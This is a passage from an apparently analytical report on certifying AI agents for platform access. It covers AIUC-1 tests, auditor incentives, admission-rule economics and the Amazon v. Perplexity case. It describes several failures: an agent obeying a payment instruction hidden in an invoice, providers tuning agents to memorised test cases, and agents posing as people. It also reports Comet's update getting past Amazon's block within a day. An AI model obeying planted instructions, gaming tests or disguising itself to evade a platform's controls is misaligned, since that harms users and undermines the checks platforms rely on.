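Older certifiers have written procedures for cancelling a certificate early. TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* requires a letter that gives the reason for a suspension and the steps that would end it. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, and TUV USA withdraws it if the company doesn't show within six months that it has taken those steps. The security company Mindgard reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC has published no such procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

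A suspension protects a bank only if the bank finds out about it, so the bank should look up a certificate's current status whenever an agent connects rather than accept a copy from the provider.

If a certificate turns out to be wrong, the certifier may owe the victims nothing. AIUC holds that certification doesn't guarantee safety and that a financial institution stays accountable for the AI it uses. The certifier normally contracts with the provider that paid for the certificate. The bakery has no contract with the certifier, so to recover its $4,200 it would probably have to prove that the certifier owed it a duty of care and was careless. A large bank is in a better position because it could accept certificates only from certifiers that promise in writing to compensate platforms and their customers for such mistakes.

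### What AIUC-1 covers

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in force, in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many concern policies and records, such as naming a person who approves changes to the agent. Six require outside tests at least every three months. For the bakery's agent, they might work like this:

| Outside test | A failure it might catch |
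|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | The agent obeys a payment instruction hidden in an invoice |
| Use of tools | The agent sends money when the owner let it only read balances |
| Invented facts | The agent makes up an account number |
| Harmful outputs | The agent lies to the mill about when it will pay |
| Outputs beyond its purpose | The agent gives a supplier medical advice |
| Other high risks | Depends on what the provider has put on its list of risks |

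These tests cover security and some of what this report calls alignment, but only a small part of competence. An agent could pass the first five and still pay an ordinary forged invoice, because the invoice contains no hidden instruction, the owner has allowed payments to the mill, and the agent copies the account number correctly from the page. The sixth test would include forgeries only if the provider had listed them as a risk, and a provider whose agent is bad at spotting forgeries has little reason to list them.

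The four requirements in the reliability area deal with invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. None sets a minimum success rate at the agent's actual job, so an agent that paid every invoice a week late could meet all four. Under an optional requirement, the provider runs a quality management system, which includes setting its own performance targets.

The published requirements also give no pass marks for the six tests. Mindgard reports that the automated part uses more than 5,000 scenarios, but explains that many are versions of the same attack, and some may not apply to a particular agent's tools. Passing them all would therefore be weaker evidence than passing 5,000 independent trials, which would mean the agent's failure rate was probably below about 1 in 1,700.

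A bank also shouldn't assume that a certified agent asks its owner before it sends money. Under AIUC-1, providers should put rate limits and transaction caps on what an agent does by itself, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional.

The certificate is therefore most useful to a bank as evidence about attacks and unauthorised actions. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser was writing about an earlier release, but the advice still makes sense, since a provider could certify an agent that answers customers' questions and advertise the certificate alongside another agent that makes payments.

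AIUC itself recommends a record that a bank could use more easily than a yes or no. The record would state the configuration tested, the date, any unresolved findings, the conditions of approval and the changes that require a new assessment. If the bakery's agent had passed on condition that it couldn't add new payees, the bank could enforce that condition itself.

### Certifiers that sell insurance

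AIUC also arranges insurance for agents and ties the price and availability of cover to the audit results, according to Reinsurance News. Kvist told Fortune that this has precedents. American insurers helped create Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash tests. *Armilla AI*, a profile by Lloyd's, describes a Canadian firm that also both assesses AI systems and arranges liability insurance for them.

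Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and often got overly generous ratings. A provider that pays for a certificate likewise wants to pass. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because they lose money if a certified agent causes losses.

How much a certifier loses from a bad certificate depends on the contract. Mindgard says that a licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims, while AIUC sets the price and earns commission, part of which may depend on the size of the claims. So a bad certificate could cost AIUC some commission, but probably much less than it costs the insurer.

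The insurer's incentive is also incomplete, because it typically pays only when the provider owes somebody money. If the bank's terms make the bakery bear the $4,200 loss and the bakery never sues the provider, the insurer pays nothing. It then has no financial reason to demand a test with forged invoices, even if such losses are common. A policy that paid the bakery directly would fix this but cost more.

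An insurer also needs past claims to learn which tests predict losses, and agents are too new to have produced many. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that traditional insurance models will struggle with a technology that changes this fast, and warns that many claims could arrive at once because agents depend on a few companies' models. It says insurers could still offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry coordinates, for instance by collecting data on incidents. Until insurers have such data, their judgement of an agent is partly a guess, although they lose money if they guess wrong.

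### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe was a well-known company that let websites display a seal if they met its privacy standards. In 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal. He looked up more than 500,000 popular sites in data from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked sites for problems such as spyware and junk email.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. A shopper who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal, although most certified sites were trustworthy. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, which are more likely to want a seal.

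Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify that a site was trustworthy, so bad sites could get the seal, and they had more reason to want it than a famous shop that people already trusted did.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous because 12% of applicants did not earn certification and every site that did had to make changes first. It could also have objected that a privacy seal doesn't promise freedom from spyware, and that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a position he disclosed. But turning applicants away doesn't prevent adverse selection, as an example with agents shows.

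Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 agents are unsafe. Certification is voluntary, and 20% of the safe agents' providers apply, compared with 60% of the unsafe agents' providers. The certifier passes every safe agent and stops half of the unsafe ones:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 180 | 30 | 14.3% |
| Not certified | 720 | 70 | 8.9% |

This certifier rejects 30 of its 240 applicants, or 12.5%, and all 30 are unsafe. Its certified agents are still more likely to be unsafe than the rest, because unsafe agents are three times as likely to apply as safe ones. The certifier would have to reject more than two-thirds of unsafe applicants before its certificate was evidence of safety.

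If the bank required a certificate from every agent, all 1,000 would have to apply. The same test would let through 900 safe agents and 50 unsafe ones, so 5.3% of those admitted would be unsafe, compared with 10% without a test. A weak certificate may therefore help when it is required, even if it does harm when it is optional. However, requiring one would put more pressure on certifiers to be lenient, because a provider that failed with one certifier would lose its access and look for another certifier.

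Stricter checks also help. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts TRUSTe with BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements and better results. A bank could test a certificate for agents by checking whether certified agents have fewer disputed payments than uncertified ones doing the same work. The bank already has the data, and it could stop accepting any certificate that made no difference.

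### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether certifiers do better when the companies they judge no longer choose and pay them. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Normally the plant hires the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the job.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the normal system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

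- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, which the researchers called backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in smoke), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

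This is stronger evidence than the TRUSTe comparison, because the researchers chose the plants at random. It also shows that honest audits can change what companies do, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on a bad report. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the overall result can't show how much each contributed.

Agent certification today looks more like the old system in Gujarat. Under AIUC-1, according to Zeltser, the provider chooses its auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. Banks could instead collect a fee from every provider that applied, pool the fees to pay auditors, and assign the auditors at random. That would help with the audit of policies and controls, but it wouldn't affect the technical tests, because AIUC runs them all itself.

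Backchecks would be easier to add. Suppose a certifier passes 100 agents in a year and 20 of them should have failed. If the banks had another tester examine ten of the 100 at random, they would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 20. Ten extra tests at $3,000 each would cost $30,000, or $100 per platform when split among 300.

Retesting an agent is harder than measuring smoke again, though. Both testers need proof that they examined the same version, and because agents are inconsistent, the second tester has to run enough cases to compare failure rates. The banks could also check whether many agents scored just above the pass mark and hardly any just below it. That pattern would be a reason to suspect the kind of reporting found in Gujarat, although providers might also have done just enough work to pass.

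### Auditors for the AI companies

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The agreement sets dates for an accord they signed in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

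An audit of the company behind a model doesn't give a bank enough reason to accept every agent built on that model. Suppose a start-up builds the bakery's agent on Claude. Anthropic's auditor may examine how Anthropic monitors its models and handles dangerous abilities. But the start-up wrote the instruction to pay overdue bills at once, connected the agent to the bakery's email and decided that it could add new payees. Anthropic's auditor may never see any of this, and another start-up could use the same model to build a much more careful agent. AIUC also argues in its response that a check of the underlying model can't establish that an agent built on it has the right controls.

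Meta's Muse is a closer case, because one company makes both the model and the agent. But an audit of Meta would help a bank only if the auditor tested Muse on tasks like the ones it does in customers' accounts. The agreement as reported doesn't require that.

Each company will also hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A company with a reputation to protect may want a strict auditor, and these auditors will probably attract more attention than those who measure smoke at textile mills. But assigning auditors at random or backchecking their work would give outsiders more reason to believe the reports.

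The audits could still supply part of the evidence for an agent's certificate. AIUC-1 already calls for the model developer's test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A start-up could hardly run those tests itself, but an outside auditor could check the results. An auditor could also check whether the developer tells its customers before it changes a model, so that the start-up and the bank behind it would know when to retest the agent.

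## How admission rules change what developers build

Agent providers can read a platform's admission rules before they build anything. A start-up has little reason to spend a year adapting its agent to a bank that might block every outside agent next month. If the bank promises to admit any agent that passes a test, the start-up has a reason to build for the test, even when doing so doesn't make the agent better.

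### A model of who controls access

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this problem with three parties: a user, an agent provider and a platform. In the bakery example, the owner spends time writing down how to handle invoices, the start-up adapts its agent to the bank's systems, and the bank improves its logins and fraud checks. They bargain over how to share the benefits only after doing this work, and none of them can recover what they have spent if the talks fail.

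The bank can wait until the start-up has built its agent and then demand most of the profit in return for access. Economists call this hold-up. If the start-up expects hold-up, it will spend less on the agent.

The model compares three sets of rules:

- **Platform control:** the bank may refuse any agent.
- **User control:** the owner may use any agent to do what the owner could do by hand, and the bank can't block it.
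- **Certified delegation:** if an agent's risk is below a published threshold, the bank may not refuse it merely for being automated. It may refuse any other agent.

The three parties divide the benefits by the Shapley value, which gives each of them its average contribution over all the orders in which they could join the deal. The provider receives

(2G + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6

Here G is what all three produce together, minus the expected harm. UA is what the user and the agent provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation, and AP and UP are the same measure for the other two pairs. UA is zero under platform control, because the bank can block the agent. Under user control, UA is positive and the provider gets a sixth of it, so the provider has more reason to invest.

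User control still leaves too much risk. The expected harm is part of G, so the provider bears only a third of it and ignores the rest when it decides how much to spend on safety.

Certified delegation deals with this by requiring a minimum investment. In the model, an agent's risk falls as the provider's investment, i, increases:

K(i) = ρ0 / (1 + ρ1 · i)

ρ0 is the risk if the provider invests nothing, and ρ1 determines how quickly investment reduces it. To qualify, the agent needs K(i) ≤ K̄, where K̄ is the threshold. Multiplying both sides by (1 + ρ1 · i) and dividing by K̄ gives ρ0/K̄ ≤ 1 + ρ1 · i, so the provider has to invest at least

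i = (ρ0/K̄ − 1) / ρ1

Zhang and Xu set ρ0 to 0.15 and ρ1 to 2, and find that total welfare is highest with a threshold of 0.0305, which requires an investment of (0.15/0.0305 − 1)/2 = 1.96. The table compares the results with an ideal in which somebody sets all three parties' investments to maximize total benefit.

| | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
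| Welfare lost compared with the ideal | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Certified delegation does better than both alternatives for any threshold between 0.022, which requires an investment of about 2.9, and 0.047, which requires about 1.1. A stricter threshold costs the provider more than the improvement is worth, and a looser one hardly changes what the provider does.

### How far to trust the result

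Zhang and Xu chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any real platform. Certified delegation also came out best in 13 of the 14 variations they tried, but the paper still contains a drafting note about making its list of variations match the code, so the check needs repeating. The three welfare losses follow from the paper's formulas, but some other entries in the same table don't. For example, the table gives the provider's ideal investment as 1.89, but the formulas give about 2.1.

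A more serious problem is that the model uses one variable, i, for both how well the agent works and how safely it behaves. Under user control, the provider already has secure access but invests only 1.08, and the welfare loss falls by only two percentage points. The other eight points come from forcing the provider to invest 1.96. Since every unit of investment also makes the agent more productive, the safety requirement is in effect a requirement to build a better product.

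In practice, safety spending often doesn't make an agent better at its task. An audit log, for example, costs money but doesn't help the agent read invoices. If the additional investment reduced only risk, an increase from 1.08 to 1.96 would cost the provider about 1.6 units and reduce expected harm by 0.017. A bank therefore can't use the model to decide whether to certify competence, compliance or both.

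In one exercise, Zhang and Xu partly separate the two. They assume that only 15% of the provider's investment goes to security under user control, and they raise the baseline risk to 0.50. Platform control then beats user control in about 46% of the combinations they compare.

Their shopping example, loosely based on Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, follows the same pattern as the main results. They scale the market to $50 billion a year and attribute $3.73 billion of the gain from certification to more productive investment, but only $0.05 billion to lower risk. They conclude that certification helps mainly because it gives providers a credible promise of access. This gives shops a reason to publish their admission rules and keep to them, but it is hardly evidence that certified agents are much safer.

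The provider also has no reason to invest more than 1.96, and may not want to invest even that much. Under the paper's formulas, its profit is about 1.18 if it qualifies and 1.41 if it doesn't, before any fee for the certificate. Zhang and Xu suggest that subsidies, lower access fees or bonds may be necessary to close such a gap. A slightly looser threshold could also close it. At a threshold of 0.033, the provider would barely choose to qualify if the certificate were free, and the welfare loss would still be only about 10%. If the certifier keeps the stricter threshold and nobody pays the difference, the provider stays uncertified and the loss returns to 19.5%.

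### More effort near the pass mark

eBay has changed the requirements for its seller badge more than once, so economists have been able to study how businesses respond to a new pass mark. In September 2009 it replaced its Powerseller badge with a stricter one, Top Rated Seller, which added limits on low ratings and disputes. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Raising the Bar*, compared about 400 eBay product categories. The new rules were the same in every category, but the share of badged sellers who stood to lose their badges ranged from under 10% to as much as 50%. They checked whether sellers changed more in the harder-hit categories. Because eBay's public ratings hardly vary, they measured quality as the share of all a seller's sales that received positive feedback.

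In the first three months, the only established sellers who clearly improved were those who lost the badge and regained it within that time. Sellers who kept the badge improved later, but those who had never had it didn't clearly change. Hui and colleagues think much of the improvement among new sellers came from a change in who joined rather than from sellers trying harder.

A second redesign shows how sellers near the pass mark responded. In September 2015 eBay announced that the badge would depend less on buyers' opinions and more on what sellers did. From February 2016, for instance, a seller could deliver no more than 5% of orders late, according to tracking data, to qualify. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) compared sellers who had delivered 5% to 6% of orders late with those who had delivered 4% to 5% late. After the announcement, sellers who were just failing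 improved by about 0.6 percentage points relative to those who were just passing.

Sellers who had been far above the new standard got worse and moved towards it. Some of this was probably chance, because sellers tend to return to normal after an unusually good year. But one would also expect it if a badge gives no credit for exceeding the standard.

An admission test for agents could have the same effect. Suppose the bank allows a failure rate of 1%. A provider whose agent fails 2% of the time has good reason to improve it, while one whose agent fails 30% of the time may give up. A provider whose agent fails 0.1% of the time could save money by switching to a cheaper model that fails 0.9% of the time and still passes. If its customers receive a million invoices a month, the switch would cause 8,000 more mistakes each month.

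The bank could avoid this by giving agents with better results more freedom. For example, an agent with a 1% failure rate might be able to send up to $500 without the owner's approval, and one with a 0.1% rate up to $5,000. The provider would then lose some of that freedom by switching to the cheaper model.

### Building to the test

The 2016 redesign also offers some evidence on whether sellers neglect what a badge no longer measures. The new criteria left out buyers' ratings of whether items matched their descriptions, and positive and negative feedback. Hui, Jin and Liu found no systematic change in the shares of items that buyers reported as not matching the description or as not received, or in the share of feedback that was positive.

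This is encouraging, but the data cover only six months under the new rules. Sellers also had another reason to describe their goods accurately, because buyers could still leave public feedback. An agent provider may have no such reason if its customers don't notice a problem. The bakery's owner would complain about a payment to a thief, but might never realise that the agent had missed an early-payment discount.

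Providers can also tailor an agent to a test more directly than eBay's sellers could. A seller has to deliver parcels on time to meet a limit on late deliveries, but a provider that gets hold of the bank's forged invoices can train its agent to recognise those forgeries without teaching it much about others. Suppose the agent catches every forgery with a layout from the test but only half of the rest. If one in five real forgeries has one of those layouts, the agent catches 60% of real forgeries despite its perfect test score.

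Keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly makes this harder. The bank also needs to look at what the test leaves out. In *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, an interview with Sifat and Alam (2026), the economists who studied the 2016 redesign recommend watching for sellers who aim for the threshold and for worse performance on anything the badge doesn't measure. A platform that sees either should change the criteria's weights or add criteria, but not so many that sellers lose focus.

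A bank could compare late payments, duplicate payments and complaints before and after it introduces a test for forgeries. If forgeries fall but late payments rise, providers may have moved their engineers from work on late payments to work on forgeries.

Platforms can also offer more than one way to pass. Camboni and Carnehl, who study how certification motivates the people it judges, find that the best pass-fail test accepts either very good results alone or acceptable results plus evidence of enough effort. A bank might admit an agent that failed in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, or one that failed in fewer than one in 1,000 and whose provider had paid outside testers to attack it. A provider would then gain less from memorising a few test cases, although the bank would have to check that the attacks were serious.

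### Small and open-source developers

A test can shut out developers who can't afford to pass it, as well as those whose agents are unsafe. Zhang and Xu extend their model to providers with different costs. A provider that had to spend twice as much for the same improvement would spend about 4.6 units to reach 1.96 and earn only about 3.5, so it would not apply.

Zhang and Xu consider this screening useful when the standard measures real risk, but warn that an unnecessarily costly or opaque standard becomes a barrier to entry. They recommend published standards, equal treatment, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal. These would help a small provider dispute an unfair decision, but the provider would still have to pay for the test.

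Testing can cost a small provider far more per customer than a large one. At the earlier price of $3,000 for a full test, a provider that had to pass separately at 300 platforms would pay $900,000. That is 90 cents per customer for a company with a million customers, but $1,800 for one with 500. If all the platforms accepted one $3,000 certificate, the smaller company's cost would fall to $6 per customer. Small providers may therefore gain more from platforms accepting each other's tests than from an easier test.

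Open-source agents are harder to fit into the admission rules. The volunteers who write one may have no income from it and no company to apply on their behalf. Anyone can edit the code, and the bank might reasonably treat each edited copy as a different agent. If the bakery's owner changed a few lines and ran the agent on the office computer, the owner would be the agent provider and would have to pay $3,000 to automate one bakery's bills.

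The evidence from eBay is partly reassuring for small businesses. Hui and colleagues found that categories where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more had 1.2% more new sellers in the first three months after the 2009 change, but the effect disappeared within a year. The best new sellers were better than before, and the worst seemed to be worse, though this second difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers roughly estimate that buyers gained 2%.

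The explanation is that a stricter badge makes buyers less suspicious of sellers without one, since some good sellers then lack one too. Sellers in the middle, who lose their badge under the stricter rules, do worst. Their prices fell by about 3% relative to those of sellers who had never had a badge.

A strict badge therefore isn't always the best choice. In *Market design and third-party certificates* (American Economic Association, 2023), Hui gives the example of Uber, where passengers need a competent driver more than an outstanding one. A lower standard could keep out the worst drivers and attract more average ones. The same may be true of agents that pay routine bills.

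However, eBay's sellers could keep trading without a badge, whereas an agent that fails an admission test can't act on the platform, so the study is better evidence about optional labels than about admission tests. It also provides little evidence about first-time developers, because about 87% of its "new" sellers were already selling in other eBay categories.

Occupational licensing is a closer comparison, because the law can stop people without a licence from doing the work. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where customers hire plumbers, painters and other home-service professionals. For each professional who replies, the customer sees a price, reviews, and a badge if the website has verified a licence.

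The website usually took about six days to verify a licence, so the researchers could compare the same professional's chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, but a first review immediately improved their chances. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

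Farronato and colleagues then compared states and occupations with stricter and looser rules. They combined requirements such as fees, exams and experience into an index. One standard deviation on it is roughly the difference between a pest controller in Oregon, who needs to pass two exams and pay $206, and a plumber in Rhode Island, who also needs five years' experience. An increase of that size went with:

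- 2.2% fewer quotes per request
- 3.9% higher quoted prices
- 3.2% higher prices for completed sales
- no detectable increase in five-star reviews or in customers' use of the website for another job

These results suggest that strict entry rules can reduce competition without making customers happier. They come from comparing places and occupations, not from a change in the law, so other differences between those places and occupations may explain part of the result. Reviews are also a poor record of rare or hidden dangers, since a customer may not learn for years that a roofer ignored basic safety measures.

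For a bank, this supports the narrow kind of test suggested earlier, which leaves qualities such as speed for the owner to judge. The later version of the study by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) also found some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. But the bakery's owner can't easily review an agent's resistance to planted instructions, so the study gives much less reason to drop tests for rare and serious failures.

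eBay's 2016 redesign points to another problem for small developers. Sales became more concentrated among fewer sellers in categories with critical buyers, relative to other categories. A standard index of concentration rose by about 8%. Hui, Jin and Liu attribute this partly to the way eBay awards the badge. It judges the seller as a whole and requires at least 100 sales a year, so larger sellers have more to gain from improving. Small sellers' share of total sales didn't clearly fall, however.

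The economists told Sifat and Alam that eBay could certify individual listings instead, so that a small seller could earn trust for one product. A bank could similarly certify an agent for one task. A developer with little money might test its agent only on paying suppliers whose account numbers the owner has already approved, and leave the more expensive test for new suppliers until it had more customers. A minimum number of past payments would be a bad requirement, because a new agent can't build a record at banks that won't admit it.

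### Agents that pose as people

If a platform treats agents worse than people, agent providers have a reason to hide that their customers are using agents. This can be easy, since an agent with the customer's password can leave its requests unsigned.

Whether hiding pays depends on what a provider expects to lose. Let b be its yearly profit from access to the bank, c the cost of passing the test, d the chance that the bank detects a hidden agent, and L any further loss if it does, such as a ban by other banks. If detection also costs the provider its profit for the year, an honest provider earns b − c and a hidden one expects (1 − d) · b − d · L. Hiding pays if

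c > d · (b + L)

For example, suppose access is worth $20,000 a year, the test costs $3,000 and the bank detects 10% of hidden agents. If a detected provider loses only that access, hiding an agent has an expected cost of $2,000, which is less than the price of the test, so the provider will avoid the test. If the provider would also lose $20,000 of business elsewhere, the expected cost rises to $4,000 and the provider will take the test.

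A provider whose agent can't pass has even more reason to hide it. Disclosing the agent earns the provider nothing, while hiding it earns an expected 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $20,000 = $16,000. The bank would have to detect half of all hidden agents to eliminate that profit. A strict test therefore tends to make providers hide the agents that the bank most needs to watch.

This could undo much of the benefit of testing. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the test rejected 80 unsafe agents and 90 safe ones. If half of the rejected agents came back posing as people, 60 unsafe agents would be active instead of 20. The bank also couldn't apply its limits for agents to the 40 disguised as people.

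Zhang and Xu's model excludes this problem by assuming that a blocked agent has no value to its user. Suppose the agent could instead get past the block and keep half of the value that user and provider could achieve with protected access. The provider's profit without a certificate would rise from about 1.41 to 1.62, and the subsidy needed to get the provider to qualify at the strict threshold would nearly double, from 0.23 to about 0.45.

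The studies of eBay and licensing can't show how common such hiding would be. eBay knows who its sellers are whether or not they have a badge, and the licensing study has no data on work that customers arranged outside the website. The two studies' results on effort and prices may therefore apply to agents only where the bank can tell an agent from a person.

Better detection would help, but it could also lead banks to block customers who merely type fast or use software for people with disabilities. Banks can also give providers a reason to declare their agents. Under certified delegation, a provider that declares its agent gets access that the bank can't withdraw just because the agent is automated. The banks that refused all outside agents in October offered no such guarantee, so a provider whose customers still wanted to use its agent had little to gain by declaring it.

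The provider of an agent that fails the test also needs a reason to declare it. The bank could let the agent read balances and prepare payments for the owner to approve. If that access were worth $17,000 a year to the provider, it would earn more by declaring the agent than the $16,000 it could expect from hiding it, and the bank could still see what the agent was doing.

Rules that apply equally to people and agents avoid the problem, because an agent can't escape them by posing as a person. If the bank holds every unusual payment to a new account until the owner confirms it, a disguised agent faces the same delay as a declared one. Equal rules work less well for limits on speed, since a cap of ten payments an hour might be generous for a person but too low for an agent that pays a large company's bills.

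## Who may refuse an agent, and on what grounds

Hiding an agent can also lead to a lawsuit. In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself. The case led to the first federal appeals court decision on how American anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

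### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of how the dispute began. Amazon told Perplexity that every AI agent had to act transparently in its store and that Comet's agent was not allowed there. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

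Amazon also alleged that Comet sent the same User-Agent line as Google's Chrome browser, according to the legal-data company HaystackID. The law firm Ropes & Gray writes that Perplexity declined to use a line that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October, and sued on 4 November. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this precedent a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their passwords.

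On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems while the case continued and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected there. She found that Amazon would probably win, because a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's own. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order eight days later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and on 4 August a three-judge panel unanimously vacated it.

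### Why the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon

The August decision depended on how the assistant works. If the bakery's owner used it to look for a dough mixer, the steps described in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* would be as follows:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the owner's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
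3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on the second mixer.
4. The owner's browser carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon.

Federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges read "whoever" as a person or company, so Perplexity's assistant, which is a tool, can't break this law. Perplexity itself could, but its servers never contact Amazon's. The one accessing Amazon's computers is therefore the assistant's user, who has an Amazon account and is allowed to use it.

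Amazon argued that the assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper directed by Perplexity's servers, which would make the access Perplexity's. The judges did not accept this on the evidence they had. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory might have made it a crime for customers to send an agent to their own accounts. The judges praised the explanation of the technology given by EFF, a digital rights group. EFF says large companies too often use this law to bully people who build tools for users.

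The distinction has little to do with the risks a shop faces, though it makes sense in a law against break-ins. An agent running on its provider's servers could buy the same mixer with the same chance of a mistake, yet its provider might be breaking the law. Ropes & Gray point out that developers run less legal risk if the user's device remains the point of contact. If they design agents this way, more agents' requests will come from customers' browsers, and platforms will find it harder to tell them from people's requests unless the agents sign them.

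On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and on 10 September the court refused (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then continued before Judge Chesney. By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon says that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. If Amazon can prove that those servers do more than the judges believed, the court's August reasoning may not protect Perplexity.

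### What Amazon can still do

The Ninth Circuit assessed Amazon's chance of winning under two anti-hacking laws and did not decide other claims. It did not order Amazon to serve agents, and it added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The court also left open the possibility of a different result if an agent had more autonomy or its provider's servers contacted the website directly.

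A platform can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ Labs, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit under the anti-hacking law in 2022, but later that year a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon may have a harder task against an agent provider such as Perplexity, because its usual argument is that its customers agreed to its conditions. It would have to show that Perplexity had also agreed to them or was responsible for the customers' breach.

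Amazon could also pursue the customers, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. A shop would gain little by suing people who want to buy from it, though it could close their accounts. Goldman sees a difficult trade-off. If courts enforce every website's terms, people could break the law by accident during ordinary browsing. If courts don't, website owners who have clearly refused an agent have little legal support, which they may need against real attacks.

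A platform can use technical means to block an agent without a court order. On the evening of 20 September, ten days after its defeat, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's conditions. Constantin reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and that Meta had declined. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

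A block works only if the platform can recognise the agent, as Amazon learned when Comet's update got past its barrier in a day.

### Safety or advertising

Amazon presents itself as protecting its customers. In its petition to the Ninth Circuit, it called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). It also argued that the August ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026).

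Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its income. It told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). FindLaw reports that Amazon disputes this and says it was worried about a "degraded shopping experience".

Both explanations may be partly true. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and advertising has little effect on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable mixer. But an agent that can log in to customers' accounts is also an attractive target for thieves.

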